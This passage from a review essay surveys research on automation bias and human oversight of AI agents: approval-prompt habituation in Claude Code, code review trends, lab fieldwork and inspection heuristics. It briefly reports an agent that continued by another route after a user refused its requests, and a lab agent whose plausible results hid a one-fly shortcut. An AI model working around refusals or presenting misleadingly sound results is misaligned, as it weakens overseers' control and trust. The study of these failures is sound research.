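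A recent experiment with specialists found a much lower rate of automation bias, but it used a different measure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. They counted an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing, as the true percentage.

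In 560 judgements made with the AI, participants switched to its side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38, which gives an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560). This rate isn't comparable with the 65% from the flight simulator, because the 560 judgements include those where the AI was right, whereas Skitka's group counted only wrong instructions. Some of the 38 changes may also be ordinary variation, because an expert who estimates 24% one week could easily estimate 27% a few weeks later without any advice. No group repeated the task without the AI, so the frequency of such changes is unknown.

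The AI reduced the average error from about 14 to 12 percentage points and raised confidence from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. A ten-second time limit did not make harmful changes more frequent, but the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 points. Experienced participants relied on the AI less. These results can help a hospital decide whether to introduce such a tool, but the experiment used only one AI display, so it can't show whether an easier-to-use display would have made the experts more or less critical.

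### Making people think before they accept

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test of a less convenient design. The researchers showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The analysis covers 199 people, who each used two designs.

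Two of the designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these added a warning when the AI was uncertain. The other three used cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision. One required the user to answer before seeing the suggestion and then allowed them to revise their answer. Another made the user wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only on request. The table gives averages for each group of designs, with ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

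| Measure | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's choice of ingredient when it was wrong | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% |
| "The system was complex" | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I found this task difficult" | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.78 | 3.62 |
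| Trust in the AI's suggestions | 3.91 | 3.72 |

Cognitive forcing clearly reduced the acceptance of wrong advice about which ingredient to remove. When the AI was wrong, though, people still did worse than those who worked alone, who found the right ingredient in 49% of the same meals. Success over all meals hardly changed, which implies that people did slightly worse when the AI was right. By a rough calculation from the averages, their success on those meals fell from 72% to 67%.

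The evidence that users disliked the better designs is weaker than people often suppose. Users rated these designs as more complex but no more difficult, and the differences in preference and trust could be due to chance. The main support comes from correlations showing that, when the AI was wrong, people tended to perform better with designs they liked and trusted less.

The effects also differed between groups of users, which the averages don't show. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, cognitive forcing cut acceptance of wrong advice from 77% to 57%, but willingness to make frequent use of the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44. Among the others, acceptance of wrong advice fell from 50% to 37%, though this result is less certain, and willingness did not fall. A company that tried both designs on employees who enjoy demanding mental work might therefore reject the more helpful design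 because they were less willing to use it.

An evaluator applying Nielsen's efficiency heuristic would very likely object to the 30-second wait. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three cognitive forcing designs, so a team could reasonably choose a less irritating one. They also suggest using cognitive forcing only for the small share of decisions where it is likely to matter, which would limit the annoyance.

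These results come from simulated advice with a short list of possible answers, and may not transfer to fluent text from language models. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, had 34 people answer employees' questions using company documents and draft replies from a language model. Some drafts contained false statements that were not in the documents. Cognitive forcing improved the answers overall, but did not significantly reduce the harm from these statements. Participants often wrote a correct answer and then added the model's text to it, even when the two conflicted. Thinking first did not always lead them to compare their answer with the draft.

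### Explanations that people find useful

Explaining the advice seems more comfortable than making people wait, and a bad explanation should expose a bad recommendation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 recruits and about 100 people in each final group. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so following it blindly was not a good strategy.

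Every assisted group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the answer, and for the law questions it was a short written argument. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence score alone and 88% when they also saw an explanation.

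On the beer reviews and law questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better than the confidence-only group when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. These opposite effects partly cancelled out, which made the overall difference small. On the book reviews, however, people who saw an explanation did about five percentage points better than the confidence-only group when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on books were easy to spot, so participants learned to rely on it less.

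This experiment measured perceived usefulness, not ease of use. For beer reviews, 70% of people found the AI's help useful when an expert had written the explanations and the system showed the opposing case whenever it was unsure. Among people who saw only its confidence score, 57% found it useful. A survey of users alone would have favoured the explanations, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

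The participants' written comments suggest a reason. In a sample of these comments, 29 people said they used the highlights to read faster and 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. A highlight can direct a reader to the sentence that supports a wrong answer and away from the one that contradicts it. Highlighting evidence for both answers made people less inclined to agree with an uncertain AI, but they rated these explanations less useful.

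### When the easier screen is also the better one

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), a University of Western Australia study, found the opposite of a trade-off. Participants managed missions for uninhabited vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. Each person used both a low-transparency display and a high-transparency one, which revealed more about the automation and its advice.

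With high transparency, participants used the advice more accurately, decided faster, and reported a lower workload, more trust and better usability. Accuracy rose along with the usability ratings, which suggests that easy screens do not always encourage blind acceptance. Greater trust did not reduce accuracy either, perhaps because people could see more clearly when the advice deserved it. This comparison is more relevant to interface design than an experiment that adds or removes an aid, because the same people used both displays. However, accuracy in this task includes accepting right advice as well as rejecting wrong advice, so the improvement does not directly measure how often people accepted wrong advice.

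When participants' trust was inappropriate, the researchers also told some of them to take their time and check the display carefully, but this feedback did not improve accuracy. Along with the failure of the word "Verify" in the flight simulator, this result suggests that a better display can help when a reminder does not.

An experiment with mazes also favours easier screens, under certain conditions. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its path through the maze. Whenever its answer was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

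In small mazes, the highlighted path did not affect over-reliance, presumably because people could solve these mazes about as easily as they could follow the path. The path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where following it was much less work than finding the way out. The researchers had also expected a reduction in medium-sized mazes but did not find one. In later experiments, explanations that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance more, as did larger payments for correct answers.

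### The cost of checking and the cost of accepting

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of getting the answer right, though not necessarily consciously. This could reconcile the mixed results, because a design that is "easy to use" may make advice easier to check, or only easier to accept.

The rule for a worthwhile check was p × d × L > c, where c is the extra cost of checking. Let k be the total effort of checking and then deciding, and s the effort of accepting without a check. The extra cost is the difference between them, so a person who weighs costs in this way checks when

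p × d × L > k − s.

The values of p, d and L here are the person's own estimates, which may be wrong. After two hundred correct batches of refunds, an employee may well underestimate p.

Suppose the employee takes 10 seconds to open the refund screen, 120 seconds to read the list and 3 seconds to approve. Approving then takes 133 seconds with the check (k) and 13 seconds without it (s), so checking adds 120 seconds. Plainer wording that halves the reading time reduces this to 60 seconds. An Approve button in the notification saves 10 seconds, but only for someone who doesn't open the list. It lowers s to 3 seconds and leaves k at 133, so checking now adds 130 seconds. Both changes make the product easier to use and could earn it a better usability score.

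A 30-second wait, one form of cognitive forcing, adds the same time to k and s, so it does not by itself change the difference between them. The wait helps if people use it to think about the problem, because that part of the check then takes no extra time, but an overseer with other work might answer an email instead. Another form, asking for an answer before showing the advice, is harder to avoid because everyone has to do some of the work before they can accept anything.

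The maze experiments support this explanation best, since the researchers deliberately varied the effort required and the payment, and most of their predictions held. The failure of reminders also fits, because telling people to check does not make checking easier. The vehicle study fits if the more transparent display made the advice easier to check, which is plausible given the faster decisions and lower workload.

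The flight simulator is a harder case. Looking at a gauge on the same screen seems to take very little effort, yet students followed 65% of the wrong instructions. A glance may have been demanding while they were following a target with the joystick, but nobody measured how demanding it was. Without such measurements, it is too easy to decide after an experiment that checking must have been demanding whenever people failed to do it.

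The effort of checking also can't explain errors by people who do check. Lyell and colleagues cite research in which participants looked at all the information they needed and still followed wrong advice. Similarly, people told to check a web agent's answers worked faster with two of the redesigned traces but caught few or no extra errors. This doesn't contradict a theory about whether people choose to check, but it shows that making checking easier doesn't necessarily make it more effective. In the maze explanations, every wrong path visibly crossed a wall, but an agent's account of its own work may contain no such sign of error.

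The explanation is therefore well supported for mazes and plausible for approval screens, where nobody appears to have tested it by varying the two kinds of effort separately. Evaluators can still ask whether a recommendation that would make a screen easier saves effort for an overseer who checks, or only for one who doesn't. They can often answer this by counting the steps for each.

| Design change | Effect on ease | Effect on wrong acceptances |
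|---|---|---|
| "Verify" added to each instruction (Skitka) | Not measured | None found |
| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | Rated more complex but no more difficult | Fell from 64% to 48% |
| Explanation of the AI's answer (Bansal and colleagues) | Not measured; some versions rated more useful | Rose for beer reviews and law questions, fell for book reviews |
| More transparent display (*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*) | Better usability and lower workload | Not separated out; overall use of advice was more accurate |
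| Highlighted path in a maze (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Designed to make checking easier, especially in large mazes | Fell in large mazes, with no clear change in smaller ones |

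## Records and field studies of people overseeing deployed agents

In the experiments with web agents, participants judged a few answers and knew that judging them was the task. People who use an agent at work are usually trying to get something else done, such as finishing a program, and approval prompts interrupt them. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Company records, surveys and field studies are better evidence of how people check agents under these conditions, although they rarely show whether a particular approval was a mistake.

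### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, and in its manual mode it asks permission for many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people check these prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

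Of about 1,050 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The margin of error for the overall rate is about two percentage points either way.

As on the refund screen, the catch rate depends on whether people look and whether looking reveals the mistake. Here, looking should usually have revealed it, because the command was clearly dangerous and the testers were professionals. If reading the prompt properly revealed the danger 90% of the time, only about 15% of testers read it properly. But some testers may have recognised the danger and approved the command anyway, since the computer wasn't theirs. If half of those who recognised the danger still approved the command, about 30% read the prompt properly. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

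Some evidence suggests that the setting matters. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 82% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. The testers might therefore have caught more of the dangerous commands if they had been working on their own company's code. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual.

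A heuristic evaluation of this prompt could not reveal the decline from 17% to 5% in how often people caught the dangerous command. The evaluator would see a command and a choice between allowing and refusing it, and would write the same report about the first prompt of a session and the fifty-first because they have the same design. An evaluator who has read about habituation could predict some decline, but its size presumably depends on how many prompts came before and how many of them were harmless, and neither number appears on the screen.

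The decline is less certain than the overall figure. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster than the others from the start. Anthropic does not explain how the researchers chose when to show the dangerous command, so it is hard to judge how much this matters.

Habituation during the session also can't explain most of the misses, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. The testers may have brought a habit of approving commands from their everyday work, or may have cared little about what happened in a test environment.

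Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so a low figure for human review supported its decision. Outside researchers have not repeated the test. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, asks for more outside confirmation of the company's claims about deliberate attacks but readily accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real".

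### Approving prompts and rejecting plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If most of the commands are safe, a careful overseer would also approve nearly all of them.

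Let w be the share of prompts that a user ought to refuse, h the share of these that the user does refuse, and f the share of acceptable prompts that the user refuses anyway. Then

approval rate = 1 − w × h − (1 − w) × f.

Very different users can have the same approval rate, as these invented cases show.

| Prompts that deserve refusal (w) | Wrong actions caught (h) | Acceptable actions refused (f) | Approval rate |
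|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| 1% | 14% | 2.9% | 97% |
| 20% | 15% | 0% | 97% |

The first user makes no mistakes, and the third approves 17 wrong actions per hundred prompts. Anthropic does not report how many of the approved actions were wrong, so the approval rate can't show which user is typical.

The contrast with plans suggests that people are willing to object to an agent's proposals in some circumstances. A plan usually arrives before work begins, while the user is still thinking about the goal, whereas a permission prompt often interrupts another task. That timing could lead users to review plans more carefully. But they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, and rejecting it may be how they ask for a revision.

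A plan also gives users more to object to. If a plan has 16 steps and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the same as for a single prompt, the chance of objecting to at least one is 1 − 0.97^16, or about 39%. The two rejection rates could therefore differ this much even if users examined each step no more carefully than a prompt. This calculation assumes that objections to different steps are independent, which is unlikely, but it shows that the higher rejection rate for plans does not prove that users check them more carefully.

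The content of the prompts may also matter. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of changed files give users the most information, while most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. User review played a part in 105 of them, including 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

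An evaluator could find this fault by inspection. They could cite the heuristic "match between system and the real world" to recommend describing the command's effects in plain words, such as "This will delete 212 files". But plainer wording may not be enough, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that was already clearly dangerous.

Many users avoid permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 80 reports in which users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. Among Claude Code users, 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules to allow such commands automatically, and most of these rules were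 broad enough to permit practically anything.

The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that users still saw. If the people most inclined to approve everything had already switched the prompts off, the figure understates how readily users let the agent act. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and three said they read the prompts carefully.

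However, people who approve fewer individual steps are not always neglecting oversight. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions, in which experienced users let the agent work for longer without approval but interrupted it more often. Some of these users may have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which could be a better use of their attention. The number of interruptions doesn't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

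### Declining attention in surveys and code reviews

People do not reliably report how carefully they read the prompts they approve. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. Yet 70% said they paid close attention to permissions. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after finding that the requests were all similar.

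Over three quarters of the respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. This would be a sensible way to limit effort, but it is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's test. The two groups were different people, but a simpler explanation may be that someone has to read a prompt to notice that it asks to delete something, so a person who has stopped reading can't become more careful when a dangerous request appears.

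Records of code review cover a longer period and don't depend on memory. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The data contain 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each reviewer's work to 36.8% in the later half.

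| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Only 52% of reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so and the rest did not change. In the same repositories, approval of agents' code rose while approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general. Reviewers normally see both kinds of code on the same GitHub page, so the page's design is unlikely to explain why the two rates moved in opposite directions.

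Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits the results best. They argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more changes but inspect them just as thoroughly, whereas these reviewers wrote fewer comments. That argument is weak because comments are a poor measure of inspection. A reviewer who reads every line of a good change may have nothing to write, and an approval needs less explanation than a request for changes. If the agents' code improved during 2025, reviewers who were as careful as before would still approve more changes and write fewer comments.

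Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out because they have no direct measure of the code's quality. The proposed changes stayed about the same size, so later reviewers did not simply have less to read. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may mean work was piling up. The records show a change in behaviour, but habituation is only one plausible cause.

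### Deadlines and parallel agents

Several causes of poor checking lie outside the interface. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, "I'm not going to read anything". The programmer would have the agent generate the code, test it and ship it if it worked. Another often approved requests without much thought when in a hurry to finish. Of the survey respondents, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

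The rule for a worthwhile check can take account of this. On a quiet afternoon, an employee can easily spare the two minutes needed to read the refund list. If those two minutes would make the employee miss a deadline, they may lose far more by reading it, and skipping the check may be reasonable from their point of view. The screen is the same in both cases, and an evaluator will probably not feel the time pressure. The severity scale also has no place to record it.

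Some participants in the first Magentic-UI study found that running several agents at once made the problem worse. A participant in the interviews by Salerno and colleagues said it was impossible to see what an agent's "sub-agents" (helper agents it starts) were doing or which instructions they followed. An evaluator could reasonably report this under "visibility of system status". But showing what every sub-agent is doing would give the overseer even more to read, and someone supervising five agents has only a fifth as much time for each.

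Reducing the workload is a management decision. A company can limit how many agents one person supervises, or allow time for review when it sets a deadline. An inspection report could recommend either, but the evaluators would need to know how the company organises its work, which they can't learn from a prototype.

### Work the overseer does not know well

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, speaking with each for about an hour in summer 2025. Most were experienced programmers, all used agents for professional work at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers described setting limits for an agent in advance, planning with it, watching it work and reviewing the result. They talked most about the final review. They rarely watched agents work, apparently because they gave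 them small tasks that finished quickly.

The developers used four shortcuts in that review. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of its work, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output and summaries for signs of trouble, and trusted the agent when the subject was new to them. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary rather than lazy, because there was more material than anyone could read. On the expected-cost view, a shortcut may well be sensible if it rarely misses a serious fault, but interviews can't show how often these shortcuts fail.

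The last shortcut is the clearest sign of automation bias and the one an inspection would be least likely to reveal. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit". Unlike people who approve an agent's work unread, this developer looked at it, but their chance of spotting a mistake depended on how well they knew Go. An evaluator would find nothing to report on a screen that displays every line clearly.

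Another developer compared the answers of two agents and was more confident when they agreed. This can be a useful check, but two agents may make the same mistake if they were trained on similar data. An interface that displayed "2 of 2 agents agree" would be easy to understand but might make the overseer too confident in both.

Letting agents write code can also make developers less familiar with their own products. One developer who wanted to change a font size spent "quite a bit of time" finding out how the code worked, because the agent had written it. Each correction means more reading, because the agent may alter other parts of the program when it fixes a fault. These interviews are consistent with Mitchell and colleagues' argument that supervising agents erodes skill, but they don't demonstrate it. The developer using Go had never had the relevant skill, and the other had become less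 familiar with one program rather than less skilled at programming.

Some developers remained very careful. One read and approved every line of serious software because they might have to explain it in a meeting and colleagues relied on them to know exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. The two kinds of work differed in what would happen if the code was wrong and who would ask about it. A team could use the same review screen for both and check one much more closely than the other.

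Scientists have even more reason to ask how an agent reached its result. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group. Its final figures fell within the permitted margin of error, so they at first appeared correct.

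When the scientists examined the agent's work, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group average, but a less typical fly would have given a wrong answer. The agent had also ignored the variation between flies that made the task scientifically meaningful. A screen that showed only the final figures would have hidden the problem, and a full record would have helped only a reader who knew that the laboratory averages each fly's data first.

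The laboratory's other example is an error that is harder to spot. An agent may pass data between Python, which numbers the first item in a list 0, and MATLAB, which numbers it 1. If the agent doesn't adjust for the difference, every label on a video of a walking fly shifts by one frame, but the program still runs without errors. As an early check on the data, the lead researcher used a simple graph of the left and right leg positions, which should alternate when a fly walks. That graph could reveal some mistakes in the analysis, but the legs would still appear to alternate if all the labels were one frame late.

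An evaluator who studied flies might recommend such a graph. However, the people who found these mistakes tested agents for a living. They had time to reconstruct what the agent had done and a professional reason to suspect it, and ordinary overseers may have neither.

### Tutors who could not see the effect of their work

Boredom can weaken oversight even when there is enough time. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course. The course offered 159 students an AI assistant for discussing exercises. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on the assistant's behaviour. If each tutor read five a week for 12 weeks, together they would cover at most 480 of the 2,493 conversations, or about a fifth.

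The project was action research, in which researchers try to improve a situation while they study it. A researcher attended the tutors' 12 weekly meetings, and the team held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires. In week nine, the researchers made six changes based on the first workshop. Tutors could now filter the conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once to reflect the tutors' comments.

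The tutors found the work repetitive, and one no longer wanted to read the conversations. They mostly considered the workload manageable. Their biggest concern was not knowing whether their comments had any effect. For the first two months the comments had none, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them change the assistant.

An evaluator could have noticed that nothing visible happened after a tutor submitted a comment and reported this under "visibility of system status". The obvious fix, a message such as "Thank you, your comment has been saved", would satisfy the heuristic, but the tutor would still have no influence on the assistant. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't make up for a missing connection between what overseers do and what the system does afterwards.

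One programmer described a related doubt to Salerno and colleagues. After the programmer refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and it was unclear whether the new approach respected the refusals. An agent may have a legitimate alternative, such as finishing the task without a restricted file. But people who come to believe that refusing changes little have less reason to read the next request.

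The tutors also had no agreed standard for the assistant's behaviour. One realised that they had judged something a problem in one chat but not in another. More information on the screen could help tutors compare their decisions, but the teaching team had to decide how the assistant should behave. Without that decision, nobody could calculate a meaningful catch rate, because tutors would disagree about which answers were wrong.

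Of the changes, the tutors most valued the filter, which let them focus on more stimulating conversations, and the page for sharing conversations, which created a sense of community. Better interface design therefore made some of the work less tedious. The tutors still had doubts about its effect, and they had only about three weeks with the new features, at a busy time of the semester.

The study measured the tutors' experience of the work, but not how many bad answers they caught. This matters for the filter, for example, which might keep tutors attentive for longer but might also lead them to choose interesting conversations over dull ones that contain serious mistakes. Tutors would probably favour the filter in a survey in either case.

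### Unclear roles and responsibility

Experts who are new to oversight may check too much. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops, each with three people who had experience of grading in computer science or psychology. Each group first checked an AI's marks for student answers on paper. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each.

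Most graders began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon found that they could not finish and described the work as inefficient, and some felt useless or frustrated. Regrading everything is the opposite of accepting whatever the AI proposes, but it can also let mistakes through because the answers graders don't reach go unchecked. They later suggested concentrating on answers where a mistake was more likely or more harmful, such as unusual answers, those given full or zero marks, and those from students just below the pass mark.

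The layout was partly to blame. One participant knew the task was to oversee the AI but fell back into old grading habits because the answers looked like an ordinary exam. When the groups designed their own interfaces in a second session, two of them replaced the accept and reject buttons for individual answers with one button to finish the whole task. They had a good reason, because a button beside every answer encourages people to judge every answer. However, an evaluator using Nielsen's heuristics might well report the missing buttons as a lack of user control.

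The same change could be harmful elsewhere. On the refund screen, a single button for the whole batch already makes it too easy to approve the laptop refund unread. Whether separate buttons help depends on whether overseers tend to redo all the work or none of it, and the evaluators would have to know which before making a recommendation. The workshop participants had almost no experience of AI grading and worked for only 20 minutes, so they might have behaved differently after a month of mostly correct marks.

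They disagreed about who was responsible for the marks. One insisted that a person had to be responsible, because "we can't say it is the AI". Another felt safer making decisions because the AI seemed to share the responsibility. A third felt bad about lowering a mark, since the student would have kept the points if nobody had intervened. An overseer who feels this way might correct marks that are too low but leave those that are too high, even after noticing both. Displaying the marks more clearly would not remove that reluctance.

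Passi and Singh warn that overseers can become "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for failures that others largely caused. They argue that overseers can intervene effectively only if they understand the system, can see its actions and have real control over it. They also recommend that organisations specify who may stop an agent, demand that it repeat its work or challenge its results, and that they give those people time and training for the job. Passi and Singh based this recommendation on fieldwork and earlier research, and did not test whether it raises catch rates.

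Suppose the refund shop expects employees to clear each batch in 30 seconds, lets only managers reject a batch, and still holds employees responsible for every wrong payment. Reading the list takes two minutes, so a careful employee would miss the target every day. Even if the shop greatly improved the wording and layout of the approval screen, employees would still have a strong reason to approve batches without reading them.

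## Inspection lists written for automation and AI agents

A team can run a heuristic evaluation using a list of principles written for automation or AI agents instead of Nielsen's ten heuristics. Researchers have published several such lists since 2018, and some explicitly mention trust or over-reliance. Evaluators using the lists that do can look for signs of automation bias even if they didn't know about it beforehand.

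### Evidence that the list matters

Changing the list can change what evaluators find. Jennifer Mankoff and her collaborators adapted Nielsen's heuristics for ambient displays, which convey information at the edge of a person's attention. Sixteen people then inspected two displays, half using Nielsen's list and half using the new one. Clarkson and Arkin, in *Applying Heuristic Evaluation to Human-Robot Interaction Systems*, report that the evaluators using the new list found more problems, and more severe ones. But those using Nielsen's list found some problems the others missed, so Mankoff's group combined nearly all of the new list with half of Nielsen's. A team inspecting an approval screen might also do best with a combined list.

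In 2006, Clarkson and Arkin wrote an inspection list for robots. Eight graduate students used it to evaluate the controls of a search-and-rescue robot. The researchers had deliberately paired the robot with an unsuitable task so that there would be many problems to find. The students' 59 reports described 21 distinct problems. One evaluator found 29% of these on average, and groups of three to five found at least 40% to 60%, the usual benchmark for an effective list.

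However, the 21 "known" problems were only those the eight students had reported, so a list can reach the benchmark without helping anyone detect over-reliance. The students also reported problems that the list barely covered. One of the most severe was that the robot's sensors were inadequate for the task, and Clarkson and Arkin later added wording about this to the list.

### Principles that evaluators can check on a screen

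Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) argue in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* that AI products tend to break Nielsen's principles, because a product that learns may not behave consistently and one that often makes mistakes can't reliably prevent errors. They started with 168 recommendations from industry guidance, public articles and research papers, sorted them into 35 concepts and kept 20. Eleven members of the team, most of them at Microsoft, then spent an hour looking for examples in real products and cut the list to 18 guidelines.

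Four of the 18 guidelines are most relevant to over-reliance. Designers should make clear how often the system may make mistakes (guideline 2), have it ask the user or do less when in doubt (guideline 10), give users access to an explanation of what it did (guideline 11), and convey how a user's actions will affect its future behaviour (guideline 16). An evaluator using guideline 16 would go straight to the refund screen's "Approve all similar" button, which lets the agent send later refunds without asking.

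Amershi and colleagues chose guidelines that evaluators could easily check by inspecting an interface. They left out "build trust" as too vague to design for. A draft included "informing the user when to take control", but the team found few examples of it and treated it as part of guideline 10. The final wording of guideline 10 covers only systems that are uncertain about the user's goals. It doesn't apply to the refund agent, which is wrong about the laptop but isn't uncertain about the employee's goal.

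This is a sensible way to make a list usable, but it favours features that products already have. If few products tell people when to step in, evaluators will find few examples of that feature, even though a list for oversight interfaces should expose its absence.

Next, 49 practitioners applied the 18 guidelines to 20 products, including email filters, navigation apps and voice assistants. After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, the researchers had 785 examples: 313 in which a product followed a guideline, 277 in which it violated one, 89 neutral cases and 106 in which the guideline did not apply. This is good evidence that the guidelines are relevant to many products, but the study didn't measure whether people catch more mistakes when a product follows them.

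One participant judged that a music service clearly followed guideline 2 because it used the phrase "we think you'll like". That wording is harmless for songs, but by the same standard an approval screen could pass by saying "We think these 41 refunds are correct" without telling the employee how often the agent is wrong. Another participant found guideline 10 hard to assess without "a lengthy period of time with the product".

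*Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021) describes a later test with 1,043 people, divided among 18 experiments, one for each guideline. Each person read descriptions of two products, one that followed the guideline and one that violated it. In the 16 successful experiments, people generally considered the product that followed the guideline more useful. But the products were imaginary, and people had no mistakes to catch. The experiments with decision aids showed that people can find an explanation useful without judging more accurately.

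### Principles about how designers work

*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), published about five months before Microsoft's list, deals with over-reliance more directly. It was written for MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government, and turns earlier research into requirements under ten themes. Part of the "calibrated trust" theme is titled "Prevent Under and Over Reliance". Its requirements are to minimise false alarms, adapt to the individual's needs, provide information about the automation's purpose and performance, show how it reached a recommendation, and state its assumptions.

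Some of the most relevant advice comes under a different theme, the design process. Designers should work out when users could become over-reliant and what would happen if they did, and should aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They should also know that people tend to monitor automation poorly when their workload is high, or when the automation does so much that they rarely practise the task themselves. This advice fits the field studies of AI agents, but it concerns what designers know and do, so an evaluator can't check it by looking at a screen.

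*Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2024) reports the same difficulty with a newer list. Its 18 evaluators could not judge the strategies that concerned the design process, because they had not helped design the products. One of these strategies was to evaluate users' mental models, their beliefs about how a system works. This could reveal misplaced trust, but it requires talking to users. Evaluators inside a company can at least ask the design team whether anyone has done so.

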